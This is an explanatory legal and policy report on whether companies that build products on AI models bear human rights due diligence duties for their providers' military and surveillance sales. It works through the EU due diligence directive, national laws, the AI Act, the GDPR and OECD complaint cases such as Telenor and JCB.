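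Campus critics disagree about which provider is acceptable. At California State University, the California Faculty Association, a staff union, contrasted Anthropic's refusal with OpenAI's hasty deal. At the University of Pittsburgh, DSGAINS, a site hosted by the university, criticised a planned AI product partly because Anthropic had partnered with Palantir in 2024 to supply the US government.

Firm A does not have to settle this argument. Under the UN's 2012 guide, a firm needs to assess only the risk of harm connected with the firm's own operations, products or services, not a partner's entire human rights record. The provider's data terms are therefore a better basis for comparison than its reputation.

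A deployer that objects to American military operations might prefer Mistral, the best-known French developer, but one that objects to all military work would not. Mistral announced a partnership with the German defence company Helsing in 2025 and has since signed an agreement with France's armed forces ministry. A European provider has a clearer benefit for data, because American authorities can order American companies to hand over messages stored abroad but have more difficulty reaching a European company with no American business. European security agencies can still request data.

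If Firm A downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, it stops paying the developer and no longer sends it any messages. This removes the main risk in Firm A's relationship with its provider, which is that an agency will get shoppers' messages from the provider.

Switching to an open-weight model does nothing to stop armies from using the same model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Days later Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors. A deployer that switched to Llama would have no influence over either use, but it would not be helping to fund them.

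Running a model takes money and staff time. If a suitable rented server cost $2.50 an hour, running it all year would cost about $21,900, slightly more than Firm A pays now, and a backup server would double that. Staff would have to install security updates and build filters that the provider used to supply. The server might also belong to Amazon or Microsoft, and its chips would probably come from Nvidia. All three companies have Pentagon agreements. A firm that wants to go further could try Apertus, an open model that two Swiss federal universities and the country's supercomputing centre released in 2025, if its answers are good enough for the job.

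### Who has left or refused, and what happened?

Most of the documented cases involve public bodies and Palantir. They are imperfect guides for Firm A because government and military work is much more central to Palantir's business than to that of a company selling a general-purpose model.

New York's public hospitals are the clearest example of a deployer leaving its provider. The Intercept (2026) reported on their Palantir contract in February, quoting a nurse who wanted nothing to do with the company in her hospital. The hospitals dropped the contract in March after pressure from organisers, according to the American Friends Service Committee (2026), a Quaker group that campaigns against Palantir. The timing supports the group's account, but politics may also have contributed. The city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has influence over the hospital network's board, and Palantir's chief executive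 had often criticised him.

The London mayor's office blocked a £50 million police contract with Palantir in 2026. The London Assembly lists the reasons for the decision: the police had seriously considered only one supplier, they had not shown value for money, and the mayor did not want public money to support firms that act "contrary to London's values". Sylhet Mirror's *Palantir’s legal action over mayor’s Met deal veto* (2026) reports that Palantir prepared to sue over the part of the decision about values and ethics. Local Government Lawyer's *Palantir moves to sue Mayor of London over blocked Met AI contract* reports that the police commissioner said the force would have to scale back its technology plans for the year. A public body that refuses a supplier on ethical grounds may therefore need commercial reasons as well. A private firm such as Firm A is generally free to choose its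 suppliers and would face much less legal risk.

A buyer can also refuse a supplier for fear of surveillance. The magazine *Republik* reported in December 2025 that the Swiss army had rejected Palantir's software after an internal assessment could not rule out American access to its data. Firm A faces the same kind of risk with its shoppers' messages, whatever the supplier's other buyers do.

Universities have mostly stayed with OpenAI despite protests. California State University renewed its contract in 2026 for $39 million over three years, although 4,000 people had signed a faculty petition against it, according to QS's *University AI contracts are renewing*. The union's complaints included the Pentagon deal and the lack of faculty consent to the original contract. *University of Edinburgh Staff Urge End to OpenAI Deal* reports that more than 350 staff asked Edinburgh not to renew with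 OpenAI. They objected to the company's military contracts and also to its apparent wish to replace knowledge workers, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh staff urge university to ditch OpenAI deal*. Edinburgh's own AI platform already offers several models, so dropping one supplier would be easier there than at a university that relies on a single product.

These cases include no small software firms. Some may have changed models over a provider's military work without announcing it, since they have no elected overseers or public contracts that would reveal the decision.

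According to a London Assembly motion, a House of Commons committee has urged the British government to end the health service's Palantir contract at a break point in February 2027, because the committee considers the company's growing role across the public sector a weakness. Firm B could negotiate a similar break clause, and could ask for another that lets it leave without penalty if the provider shares its shoppers' data with a security agency.

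## Would the EU due diligence directive reach AI providers or their customers?

No authority can fine Firm B for ignoring the UNGPs. From July 2029, however, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) will legally require very large companies that do business in the EU to carry out due diligence. The EU adopted the directive in 2024 and cut it back in February 2026 with a second directive, Omnibus I.

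The CSDDD could reach a provider's military work in two ways. A large deployer such as Firm B has to check its suppliers, including its AI provider. The provider may also have duties of its own if it sells enough in the EU. Neither duty covers what an army does with an ordinary commercial model. The provider's duty might cover harm it helps cause by adapting a model for an army, but the directive's wording is open to dispute.

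### Which companies does it cover?

An EU directive takes effect through national laws that each member state passes. The amended text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 on corporate sustainability due diligence* (2026), has different tests for companies from inside and outside the EU:

- An EU company must comply if it has more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion.
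- A non-EU company must comply if its turnover within the EU is above €1.5 billion, however many people it employs.

A parent company can also qualify if its group as a whole passes the test. In every case the company has to pass for two financial years in a row.

The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, explains that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers and the most money for due diligence. It also cites a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence rules a major source of regulatory burden.

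Firm B is well above the thresholds and Firm A is far below them. The directive covers Firm C only if that firm or its parent is very large.

A third test covers franchises and similar licensing deals that bring in more than €75 million a year in royalties. The deals must give the businesses a common identity and uniform methods. A provider's licence to Firm A would not normally qualify, because Firm A sells its assistant under its own name.

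### Dates, fines and lawsuits

Member states must pass their national laws by 26 July 2028, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029. They must publish an annual statement beginning with the financial year that starts in 2030.

Each member state must appoint an authority that can investigate companies, order them to stop a breach, and fine them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which for Firm B would be €300 million. If a company does not pay a fine on time, the authority must name it publicly.

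Any person or organisation can send an authority evidence that a company is failing in its duties. Firm A could therefore report its own provider, and the authority would have to assess the evidence and tell Firm A the result. But the report would have to concern one of the provider's duties under the directive.

The 2024 version of the directive gave people who had suffered harm a common EU ground for suing a company. Omnibus I removed it and left liability to national law, which makes it harder for them to sue. If a national court holds a company liable for failing to carry out due diligence, the victims must still receive full compensation. They must be given at least five years to sue, and a court can order the company to hand over evidence if the claim is plausible.

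Omnibus I also removed a rule that would have applied these liability provisions even where another country's law governed the claim. Courts in the EU normally apply the law of the country where the damage happened. A family suing a company in Europe over an airstrike abroad might therefore have to rely on foreign law, unless the member state chose to keep the rule.

### Firm B and its provider

Firm B must look for harm in its own operations, those of its subsidiaries, and its "chain of activities", the directive's term for the suppliers and distributors a company must check. A supplier's work is part of the chain if it is "related to the production of goods or the provision of services" by the company. The definition includes design, raw materials, manufacture, transport and the development of a product or service.

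The provider is a direct business partner of Firm B if the two have a contract, and an indirect one if Firm B buys through a reseller. Training and running the model behind Firm B's shopping assistant and storing shoppers' messages are all related to a service that Firm B offers. Firm B might have to consider, for example, whether the people who labelled the training data worked in abusive conditions. It is less clear whether an AI tool that only summarises staff meetings would count, because Firm B does not offer it to shoppers.

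The provider's sale to an army has no such connection with Firm B's shop. "Related to" is a broad phrase, but if it covered a sale just because the revenue helps pay for the model, Firm B's chain would include every sale the provider made, and the definition's list of activities would serve no purpose.

A better argument is that refining models under the Pentagon's 2025 contracts would be part of developing Firm B's service if it also improved the model behind Firm B's assistant. Firm B would then have to check that work for harms, such as the use of unlawfully obtained training data. An attack with the military version would still be outside Firm B's chain of activities.

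The rules on leaving a supplier also suggest that a customer's duties don't extend to its provider's military sales. As a last resort, a company must suspend the relationship "with respect to the activities concerned". Firm B buys no military services from its provider, so it would have no such activities to suspend.

If the provider gave shoppers' messages to an agency that used them to persecute someone, however, Firm B would probably have to treat this as harm in its chain. The provider holds those messages to supply Firm B's service, and the directive protects people against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. For Firm B, the directive therefore has much the same result as the narrow reading of a direct link under the UNGPs.

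### What Firm B could ask

Firm B would begin with a scoping exercise to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It may use only reasonably available information at this stage, so it generally would not question its suppliers. It would then examine the riskiest areas in depth. A retailer might well find these in clothing factories and never examine its AI provider.

If Firm B did examine its provider, Omnibus I would allow it to ask only for information that it needed. If the provider had fewer than 5,000 employees, Firm B would also have to show that it could not reasonably get the information another way. A provider never has to disclose classified information, or anything else that would put a state's essential security interests at risk. It can usually protect its trade secrets too, although it may have to reveal information that Firm B needs to identify a harm.

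Firm B therefore could not use the directive to demand answers about its provider's military sales. It could probably still ask about those sales when negotiating a contract, because the limits apply to requests made for the in-depth assessment.

Firm B would also have to seek a contractual promise that the provider will follow Firm B's code of conduct. According to the recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which lawmakers explain a directive, a company only has to seek this promise, since it may not get one. Under the recitals in the 2024 version published by the Council of the EU (2024), a supplier's refusal to give information would not count against Firm B if Firm B had no legal way to force an answer. Firm B would still have to be able to explain why it could not get the information.

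Firm A might receive such questions even though it has no duties under the directive. If a retailer as large as Firm B bought Firm A's assistant, Firm A would become the retailer's direct business partner, and the model's provider an indirect one. The retailer would have to offer Firm A fair contract terms and pay for any independent check on whether Firm A follows them.

### Which providers sell enough in the EU?

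Only the turnover test applies to American providers. According to the Council's recitals, an employee threshold would be difficult to apply abroad because the directive relies on the EU's definition of an employee.

Companies often report revenue for Europe as a whole, or for Europe together with the Middle East and Africa, so outsiders may have to estimate the EU figure. Anthropic took in about $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At an assumed rate of $1.20 to the euro, the EU revenue threshold is $1.8 billion, or 5.4% of that total. The EU accounts for roughly a sixth of the world economy, so Anthropic has very probably passed the threshold. OpenAI is similar in size and probably has too.

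The directive would reach Google, Microsoft and Amazon even more easily, because it counts a group's whole turnover, including advertising, office software and online shopping. xAI is part of SpaceX, so SpaceX's sales of satellite internet in the EU would count along with xAI's sales of its models.

A European provider could fall outside the directive even if it sold as much as an American provider that the directive covers. Mistral, the French developer, would have no duties under it until it had more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion. A deployer that switched from an American provider to Mistral might therefore be buying from a company with fewer legal duties.

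The directive covers a non-EU company only if it meets the turnover threshold two years running, based each time on turnover in the year before the last financial year. For duties that start in July 2029, the relevant years are probably 2026 and 2027, so providers' current sales could determine which of them have to comply.

A provider that the directive covers will be supervised by the authority of the member state where it has a branch or, if it has none, where it earns most of its EU turnover. The national authorities must jointly publish an indicative list of the non-EU companies covered, so Firm A will be able to check whether its provider is on it. The fines could be large. Even if Anthropic earned no more revenue in 2026, 3% of its turnover for the year would be about $1 billion.

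### What the provider must check after a sale

A provider that passes the turnover test has to check the companies that supply its data, chips and computing power. If an army gives it training data, the provider might have to treat the army as a supplier and ask how it obtained the data, though it could not insist on classified information.

The duty after a sale is much narrower. The chain of activities then includes only the distribution, transport and storage of a company's products, and only where a business partner does this for the company or on its behalf. It does not include use of the product, so an army's use of a model to choose targets is outside the provider's chain.

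Many AI sales also fail an earlier condition, because the list refers to products, and the Council's recitals exclude from the chain what downstream partners do in connection with a company's services. Access to a model through an API looks like a service. A copy that a provider installs on a classified network looks more like a product, but the army still does not distribute it for the provider.

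A cloud reseller might count as a distributor if the model is a product and the reseller sells it on the provider's behalf. The provider would then have to check the reseller's conduct, but still not what the reseller's buyers do with the model. Firm C probably would not count as a distributor, because it sells its own product to the border agency for its own profit.

The directive also excludes distribution from a company's chain of activities when the product is subject to export controls on weapons or dual-use goods and a government has authorised the export. According to the recitals, EU rules on dual-use exports already cover cyber-surveillance software, and governments should consider whether a buyer might use it for repression or serious violations of human rights. A large arms maker would still have to check its suppliers and its own operations.

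Export controls are a weak reason for leaving military AI out of the directive. A provider ordinarily needs no export licence to sell to its own country's army, so neither the directive nor export controls cover such a sale.

### Could adapting a model count as the provider's own operations?

The directive covers a company's own operations in full, without the limits it places on distribution. Providers do more for armies than supply a standard product. OpenAI, for example, places engineers with the US military to help personnel use its system. If a provider's staff trained a model to recognise vehicles in drone footage for an army that attacked civilians, could the provider be responsible for its part in the attacks?

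Whether the directive reaches AI providers or their customers depends on how it classifies a company's involvement in harm. Its categories match the three in the UN Guiding Principles, but it uses only the word "cause". According to the Council's recitals, this wording avoids confusion with terms that already have a meaning in national law.

| UNGPs | CSDDD | What the company must do under the CSDDD |
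|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company alone causes the harm | Prevent or end the harm and repair the damage |
| Contribute | The company causes the harm jointly with a subsidiary or business partner | Prevent or end the harm and repair the damage in proportion to its part |
| Directly linked | Only a business partner in the chain of activities causes the harm | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm; repair is voluntary |

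The last category is much narrower than the UNGPs' version, which includes clients and others who use a company's products. The middle one is close to the OECD's definition of contribution. According to the recitals, a company jointly causes harm if it substantially facilitates or incentivises harm by a business partner, but minor or trivial contributions do not count. Firm B's ordinary fees would therefore not make it a joint cause of harm by its provider's military customer.

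A provider that builds targeting software for an army does far more than a customer that pays the provider a fee. The directive defines a direct business partner as an entity that has a commercial agreement with the company related to the company's operations, products or services. An army that has a contract with the provider seems to fit. For harm that a partner causes alone, the directive specifies a partner "in the chain of activities", but it omits those words for joint harm. On a literal reading, a provider could therefore jointly cause harm with an army outside its chain.

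The recitals give this reading some support, since they say that a company must act on harm it causes, alone or jointly, even if third parties outside its chain also cause it.

A provider's lawyers would reply that this reading brings back in what clients do with a product, which lawmakers deliberately left out. The article on the directive's subject refers only to the operations of a company, its subsidiaries and its partners in the chain of activities. The recitals state that companies should change harmful designs, but they link this to harm in the upstream and downstream parts of the chain. Recitals also cannot add duties to a directive, though they can help to interpret it.

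The literal reading is more convincing when a provider has adapted a model to a dangerous task, because the provider would answer for its own engineering and not for everything its client did. It is weak for a standard model, which an army could use for thousands of harmless jobs. Courts have had no chance to decide, since the duties do not apply until July 2029. An authority that took up such a case might also be unable to get the evidence, much of which would be on a foreign army's classified network.

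### Does the directive protect the right people?

An unlawful airstrike or the mass interception of private calls could violate rights listed in the directive's annex, so the list would not prevent the directive from covering military and surveillance work. The annex includes the rights to life, liberty and privacy, the ban on torture, and the freedoms of belief, association and peaceful assembly.

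The directive's annex does not list freedom of expression, an omission that matters if an agency uses a model to find government critics. But the right is in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the annex names among its sources. An unlisted right from one of those sources counts if a company can abuse it, the abuse directly harms an interest the treaty protects, and the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk.

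The annex's sources do not include the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the laws of war, but the conventions would still matter to any claim about the right to life in wartime. Under the Council's recitals, companies should also adapt their codes of conduct to conflict areas consistently with the conventions.

### How lawmakers narrowed the rules on clients

The European Commission's first proposal, from February 2022, was broader. The text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71* (2022), covered a company's "value chain" where the company had an established business relationship, and it defined the value chain to include the use and disposal of a product. An army's use of a model might have fallen within that definition if the provider had a lasting relationship with the army.

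The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Will the EU turn a blind eye to human rights impacts* describes strong opposition among some member states to any duty beyond the supply chain. By January 2024, negotiators had replaced "value chain" with "chain of activities", as Rothenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show in *Synopse zur Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CS3D)*, a line-by-line comparison for the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Omnibus I raised the size thresholds but did not change the definition of "chain of activities".

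Campaigners argued that the narrower wording would miss the technology industry's worst harms, which tend to happen when someone uses a product. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *BHRRC call for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* asked lawmakers to cover the design, sale and use of technology, and said that voluntary standards gave companies too little reason to act. OHCHR also wanted the law to cover clients and users.

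*Setting the record straight*, a briefing by the Dutch research group SOMO, accuses opponents of misrepresenting the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD guidelines, which it says have covered the whole value chain since 2011. SOMO is right about the standards, as the OECD's current definition of a business relationship confirms. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence* adds that companies should act before and at the point of sale, when a provider has the most control over what an army can do with its model.

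The best argument for a narrower law is consistent with all of this. BusinessEurope (2026), a federation of national business associations, points out that the international standards are voluntary and were never meant to be binding law, so full alignment "should not be expected or pursued". It also argues that companies often have incomplete information and cannot be expected to change how foreign governments behave. A company might reasonably object to a fine of 3% of its turnover for a use it could not see.

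That objection is strong when a provider has millions of buyers and knows little about most of them. It is weaker for a military contract, because the provider knows the buyer, negotiates the terms and may send its own staff. Lawmakers could have required checks on sales to armed forces, police and intelligence agencies without making companies answer for every user. The provider might still be unable to see how an army used the model, but before signing it could examine the army's record and decide which uses to permit.

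A member state may be able to fill part of the gap. The *Transposition guide for the CSDDD* from FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, urged governments to include clients and users in their national laws. Omnibus I has since given governments less room to go further than the directive. They may still adopt stricter rules for specific products, services or situations, but not for the due diligence process in general or for a whole sector. A rule on AI models sold to security agencies might qualify.

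The EU could also change the definition. By July 2031 the Commission must report on whether the chain of activities needs revising, whether the size thresholds are right, and whether high-risk sectors need their own approach.

### The Commission's 2026 consultation

The Commission must publish guidelines on how to carry out the duties before they begin. It opened a public consultation on 12 June 2026, due to close on 24 July, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026). The closing date later moved to 14 August, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU Commission runs consultation on CSDDD implementation guidelines* (2026). The Commission plans to adopt a set of guidelines in the first quarter of 2027, before the 26 July 2027 legal deadline for the general guidelines.

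Some of the Commission's questions concern conflict-affected and high-risk areas. It asked what stops companies from carrying out due diligence there, whether they need help identifying risky places outside active war zones, and which methods of conflict analysis have worked. Most of the other questions that campaigners answered concern suppliers, including purchasing practices, living wages and factory audits.

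The replies differ on how far the guidelines should go. In the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) Guidelines*, campaigners ask the Commission to include surveillance technology in its examples of harm and to list warning signs such as the suppression of civil society. They also want the guidelines to show how a company only linked to a harm can become a joint cause of it by persistently failing to act. OHCHR interprets the UNGPs in much the same way. If the Commission agreed, Firm B would run a greater legal risk by ignoring reports that its provider had passed shoppers' messages to an abusive agency.

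BusinessEurope wants non-binding guidelines that create no new duties and set no standard for deciding whether a company is liable. It also says a general or unverified allegation should not automatically oblige a company to investigate in depth. That would protect Firm B from having to investigate every rumour about its provider. But much of the evidence on military AI comes from journalists' unnamed sources, and a company could too easily dismiss such reports as unverified.

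Both sides mention secrecy laws or other national laws that obstruct due diligence. BusinessEurope asks the Commission to explain what companies should do when a foreign law forbids them to collect or share information. The Business and Human Rights Centre suggests that where due diligence is impossible, a company should consider suspending or ending the relationship. For an AI provider with classified contracts, how the guidelines handle such laws could matter more than any other part of them.

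The Commission cannot use its guidelines to add an army's use of a model to the chain of activities, because only lawmakers can change the definition. It could use them to clarify whether a model is a product or a service, and whether adapting one for a client counts as the provider's own operations. Guidance for particular sectors has no deadline, and BusinessEurope wants the Commission to gain experience with the general guidelines first. Until the Commission answers these questions, deployers should rely on the legal definition rather than on summaries. For example, the Commission's website says that the rules apply across companies' "global value chains", which could lead Firm B to think they cover its provider's other clients.

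The table sets out how the directive would apply to the three firms and to two kinds of provider.

| Company | Does the CSDDD cover it? | What it would have to check | Would that include an army's use of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (12 staff) | No, though large buyers may send it questions | Nothing | No |
| Firm B (30,000 staff, €10 billion turnover) | Yes, from July 2029 | Its own operations, and suppliers' work for its shop, including the provider's handling of shoppers' messages | No |
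| Firm C (sells to a border agency) | Only if it or its group has more than 5,000 staff and €1.5 billion in turnover | Its suppliers and its own work, possibly including harm that it jointly causes with the border agency | No |
| American provider with more than €1.5 billion of EU turnover | Yes, from July 2029 | Its own operations, its data and chip suppliers, and any distributors of its products | Not for a standard model; arguable for one that it adapted for the army |
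| EU provider with 5,000 staff or fewer | No, unless it belongs to a group above the thresholds | Nothing | No |

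## Which other laws and complaint procedures apply?

Companies in France, Germany and Norway must already follow national due diligence laws, years before the CSDDD's duties begin. Like the CSDDD, these laws mostly cover suppliers. The main laws on AI leave out military use. Someone harmed by a provider's military work can complain to a National Contact Point (NCP), which cannot award compensation, or sue, which became harder in the United States in June 2026.

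### France, Germany and Norway

France's 2017 duty of vigilance law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Each must publish a plan to prevent serious human rights violations in its own activities and those of the companies it controls and its regular suppliers and subcontractors. A supplier's activities count only if they are connected to its work for the company. If Firm B had its head office in France, its plan would have to consider how the provider handles shoppers' messages, but not the provider's sale to an army.

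Campaign groups and others with a legitimate interest can formally ask a company to correct its plan. If it does not comply within three months, they can ask a Paris court to order it to do so. Victims can sue for damages if a proper plan would have prevented the harm.

A large French provider might have to include its military sales in its plan, because selling is one of its own activities. Campaigners made a similar argument in 2023, when they sued the bank BNP Paribas over its loans to oil and gas companies. But Mistral is far too small for the law to cover it, and the largest providers have their head offices in the United States.

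Germany's supply chain act applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. It covers the steps needed to make a product or provide a service, up to delivery to the end customer, so it does not cover what an army does with a model afterwards. People who say a breach has harmed them can ask the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control to investigate. The act gives them no new right to sue for damages.

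The German government has been weakening the act. In September 2025 it proposed a bill that would abolish companies' annual reports and reduce the grounds for fines until Germany applies the CSDDD, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). The economy ministry also told the enforcement office to pursue only "serious" violations, and the office shut down its online reporting form in November. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, debated the bill in January 2026.

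The basic duties would remain under the bill, according to *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*, a summary by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK). The bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*, also keeps the duty to document the checks. Firm B would therefore still have to examine its suppliers, but outsiders would no longer get an annual report of its findings.

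The Norwegian Transparency Act, in force since July 2022, covers much smaller firms. A business must comply if it exceeds at least two of three thresholds: 50 employees, a turnover of 70 million kroner (roughly €6 million) and assets of 35 million kroner. Foreign companies of that size must comply too if they sell in Norway and pay tax there. When parliament passed the act, officials expected it to cover about 9,000 businesses. Firm A would probably be too small.

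These businesses must carry out due diligence based on OECD guidelines and publish an account of it by 30 June each year. Anyone, in Norway or elsewhere, can ask a company in writing how it deals with human rights harms, including harms connected with a particular product. The company normally has three weeks to answer. It may refuse a request that is too vague or that would expose trade secrets, but it may not use those grounds to hide an actual violation of fundamental human rights that it knows about. Classified information is exempt.

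A shopper could therefore ask Firm B which company supplies the model behind its assistant and what Firm B has found out about how that company handles messages. Firm B would not have to report on an army's attacks, because the act covers only harm that a firm causes, contributes to, or is connected to through its suppliers and business partners. Firm A could also send its provider a request if the act covers the provider. The provider would then have to explain how it deals with any harm it has contributed to, which could include harm from a military sale.

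Enforcement is cautious. In autumn 2024 Norway's Consumer Authority imposed a NOK 450,000 fine on the clothing chain Lager 157 for failing to provide information, according to Alsos (2026), a letter to the responsible minister from a former complainant, two campaigning organisations and the journalists' union. The letter asks the government to treat two breaches as enough for a fine, which suggests that the current wording, "repeated" breaches, is open to dispute. It also asks the government to drop the rule that the authority must first negotiate with a company. The ministry was already considering changes. Its June 2025 press release, reposted by the law blog lcbackerblog (2025), describes an evaluation of the act as groundwork for them.

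### AI laws and their military exemptions

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. Lawmakers justified the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is a better framework for military AI. A targeting system for an army is therefore outside the Act, however dangerous it is. If an agency also uses an exempt system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use.

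The Act has no general exemption for police and border agencies. It treats several of their uses of AI as high-risk, including tools that assess whether a traveller poses a security risk or that help officials examine asylum claims. If Firm C sold such a tool to an EU border agency once the rules for high-risk systems apply, it would have to manage the risks, keep technical records and design the tool so that officers can oversee it. These duties might not apply to software that only translated forms.

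Firm C's sales outside the EU could instead come under export controls on surveillance technology. Human Rights Watch found in *European Union surveillance technology sold to rights violators* (2026) that these controls had failed to stop exports to governments known for spying on activists and journalists.

The Act helps Firms A and C as buyers because it requires model providers to give certain information to businesses that build AI systems on their models. The documentation must cover:

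- what the model is meant to do, and the kinds of system that can include it
- the provider's acceptable use policy and licence
- the model's architecture, size, and input and output formats
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it

Firm A could use the last item to ask whether any recordings came from a security agency, although the provider may protect its trade secrets. The list does not include the model's other buyers. Open-weight developers do not have to supply this documentation unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Firm B is entitled to the documentation only if it builds its own system on the model instead of buying a finished product.

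If the documentation is missing, Firm A can complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It cannot use that complaint to challenge a military contract.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has similar gaps. It excludes national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights. The convention binds the states that join it and leaves them to decide how to regulate companies. Neither Firm A nor someone under surveillance can use it to bring a claim against a provider.

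### Data protection complaints

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, is more useful to someone whose messages reach an agency. It applies to firms of any size that have a base in the EU or offer services to people there. If Firm A serves shoppers in the EU, the firms that handle their messages must protect those messages and may use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees of data protection. Shoppers can complain to a data protection authority without a lawyer and sue for compensation.

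Campaigners are trying to use the same law against a provider's military work. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about Microsoft in December 2025, and its director said the company's technology had endangered millions of Palestinians, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025). The complaint includes internal screenshots from whistleblowers that reportedly show how Microsoft helped Israeli officials move large surveillance files from European servers to Israel. The council asked the Irish regulator to investigate and stop any unlawful processing, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025).

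This approach depends on where a company handles the data and who controls it. It would be hard to use against an AI provider whose model runs on an army's own classified network, because the provider may hold none of the data.

### How a complaint to a National Contact Point works

About 50 governments have agreed to run an NCP. Anyone with an interest in a matter can complain, including victims, trade unions and campaign groups acting for people who cannot safely give their names. The complaint must be about a multinational company that operates in or from one of the participating countries. If Firm A does business in only one country, it may fall outside the system, though the OECD does not define "multinational" precisely.

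A complaint to the British office goes through these steps, and other offices use similar ones:

1. The office makes an initial assessment of whether the complaint deserves further examination.
2. If it does, the office offers mediation, which either side may refuse.
3. If mediation fails, the office examines the complaint itself.
4. It publishes a final statement, usually with recommendations, and may check a year or so later whether the company has followed them.

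NCPs cannot fine a company, order compensation or force it to hand over documents. They put pressure on companies mainly through publicity. They are also government offices, so anyone who complains about an American provider's sale to the Pentagon might be asking the American NCP to examine its own government's purchase.

### Cases about technology sold to armies and police

A complaint against Gamma International, a British spyware seller, formally succeeded. Privacy International's *OECD Complaint v. Gamma (Surveillance Technology Exports from UK to Bahrain)* explains that campaigners accused the company of exporting software to Bahrain, where the authorities detained and tortured dissidents. The British NCP could not confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but in 2014 it still found the company's conduct inconsistent with the OECD guidelines. It recommended that Gamma consider international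 evidence as well as sanctions lists, and cooperate with official processes that help victims.

Gamma ignored the recommendations. The UK National Contact Point's *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International* (2016) concluded that the company had made no progress "(or effort)". By then a leak had provided new evidence that appeared to show Gamma communicating with a Bahraini client from 2010 to 2012. The company had stopped actively trading in 2013, so bad publicity may have had little effect on it.

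A related complaint in Germany concerned Trovicor, a former Siemens unit that sold monitoring systems. According to OECD Watch, the German NCP offered to mediate about the company's management but refused to consider its role in abuses in Bahrain because it found the allegations unsubstantiated. The complainants rejected the offer, and the NCP closed the case in May 2014.

General-purpose products are harder cases. Besides the BT complaints described earlier, the British office considered one about JCB, a maker of construction machinery. Campaigners said that JCB machines were used in at least 60 of 266 demolitions of Palestinian property in one year. The UK National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2021) accepted that JCB had a business relationship with its only dealer in Israel, but found no proof that the machines in the photographs had come from that dealer, since they could have come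 from the second-hand market.

The office also reasoned that JCB had no leverage over anyone beyond the dealer. OECD Watch argues that the office was wrong to find no direct link, because JCB had only one dealer in the country. The objection has some merit, since a direct link does not depend on leverage. The lack of proof of where the machines came from is a better reason for the decision.

JCB still lost on two other points. It had no policy committing it to human rights, and it had carried out no human rights due diligence. The office held that the allegations were serious enough to require an assessment even if JCB believed it had no link to the demolitions.

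### Telenor and the data of its users in Myanmar

The case most relevant to Firm A's own product concerns data. Telenor, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, ran a mobile network in Myanmar with 18 million subscribers when the army seized power in February 2021. That July, SOMO complained to the Norwegian NCP on behalf of 474 local organisations. They objected to the sale of the network because they feared the buyer would pass users' data to the junta.

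The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025), which took more than four years, found that Telenor had complied with all the junta's requests for past user data. Telenor had not deleted the data stored in the country, and that data went to the new owners along with equipment for intercepting calls. Telenor said that refusing the requests would have endangered its employees. The office accepted that the threats were real, but held that the company should have weighed the risks to employees and users case by case, rather than putting employees' safety first in every situation.

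The office did not decide whether Telenor's data had led to any particular arrest. It considered that giving user data to a junta that uses it to watch political opponents "may be regarded as contribution" to abuse. But it saw no need to decide exactly where Telenor's involvement fell between contributing to abuse and being directly linked to it, since the company had already agreed to help with remedies. It recommended that Telenor support a fund for people in Myanmar put at risk by their digital traces.

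It also listed steps Telenor could have taken before the coup, such as warning users and looking for ways to store less data. Firm A can do the same much more easily. Once an agency has demanded the data, there may be no safe way to refuse.

Telenor (2025) disputes several of these conclusions and says that it acted under heavy pressure and on the information it had at the time. In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit filed a class action on behalf of users whose data had reached the army, according to SOMO's *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*.

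### Could a complaint against a deployer succeed?

A complaint that Firm A or B was responsible for an army's attacks would probably fail. None of the companies in these cases faced a complaint merely because it shared a supplier with the abuser. The British office did not find a direct link even for JCB, whose machines appeared in the photographs.

A complaint about due diligence has a better chance. After the JCB decision, Firm B could not safely ignore due diligence just because it has no link to the army. If it had no human rights policy and had never checked its AI provider, an NCP might criticise it for that alone. A short written record would be a good defence for Firm A. A complaint that either firm had exposed its users' messages to an abusive agency would be stronger still, as the Telenor case shows.

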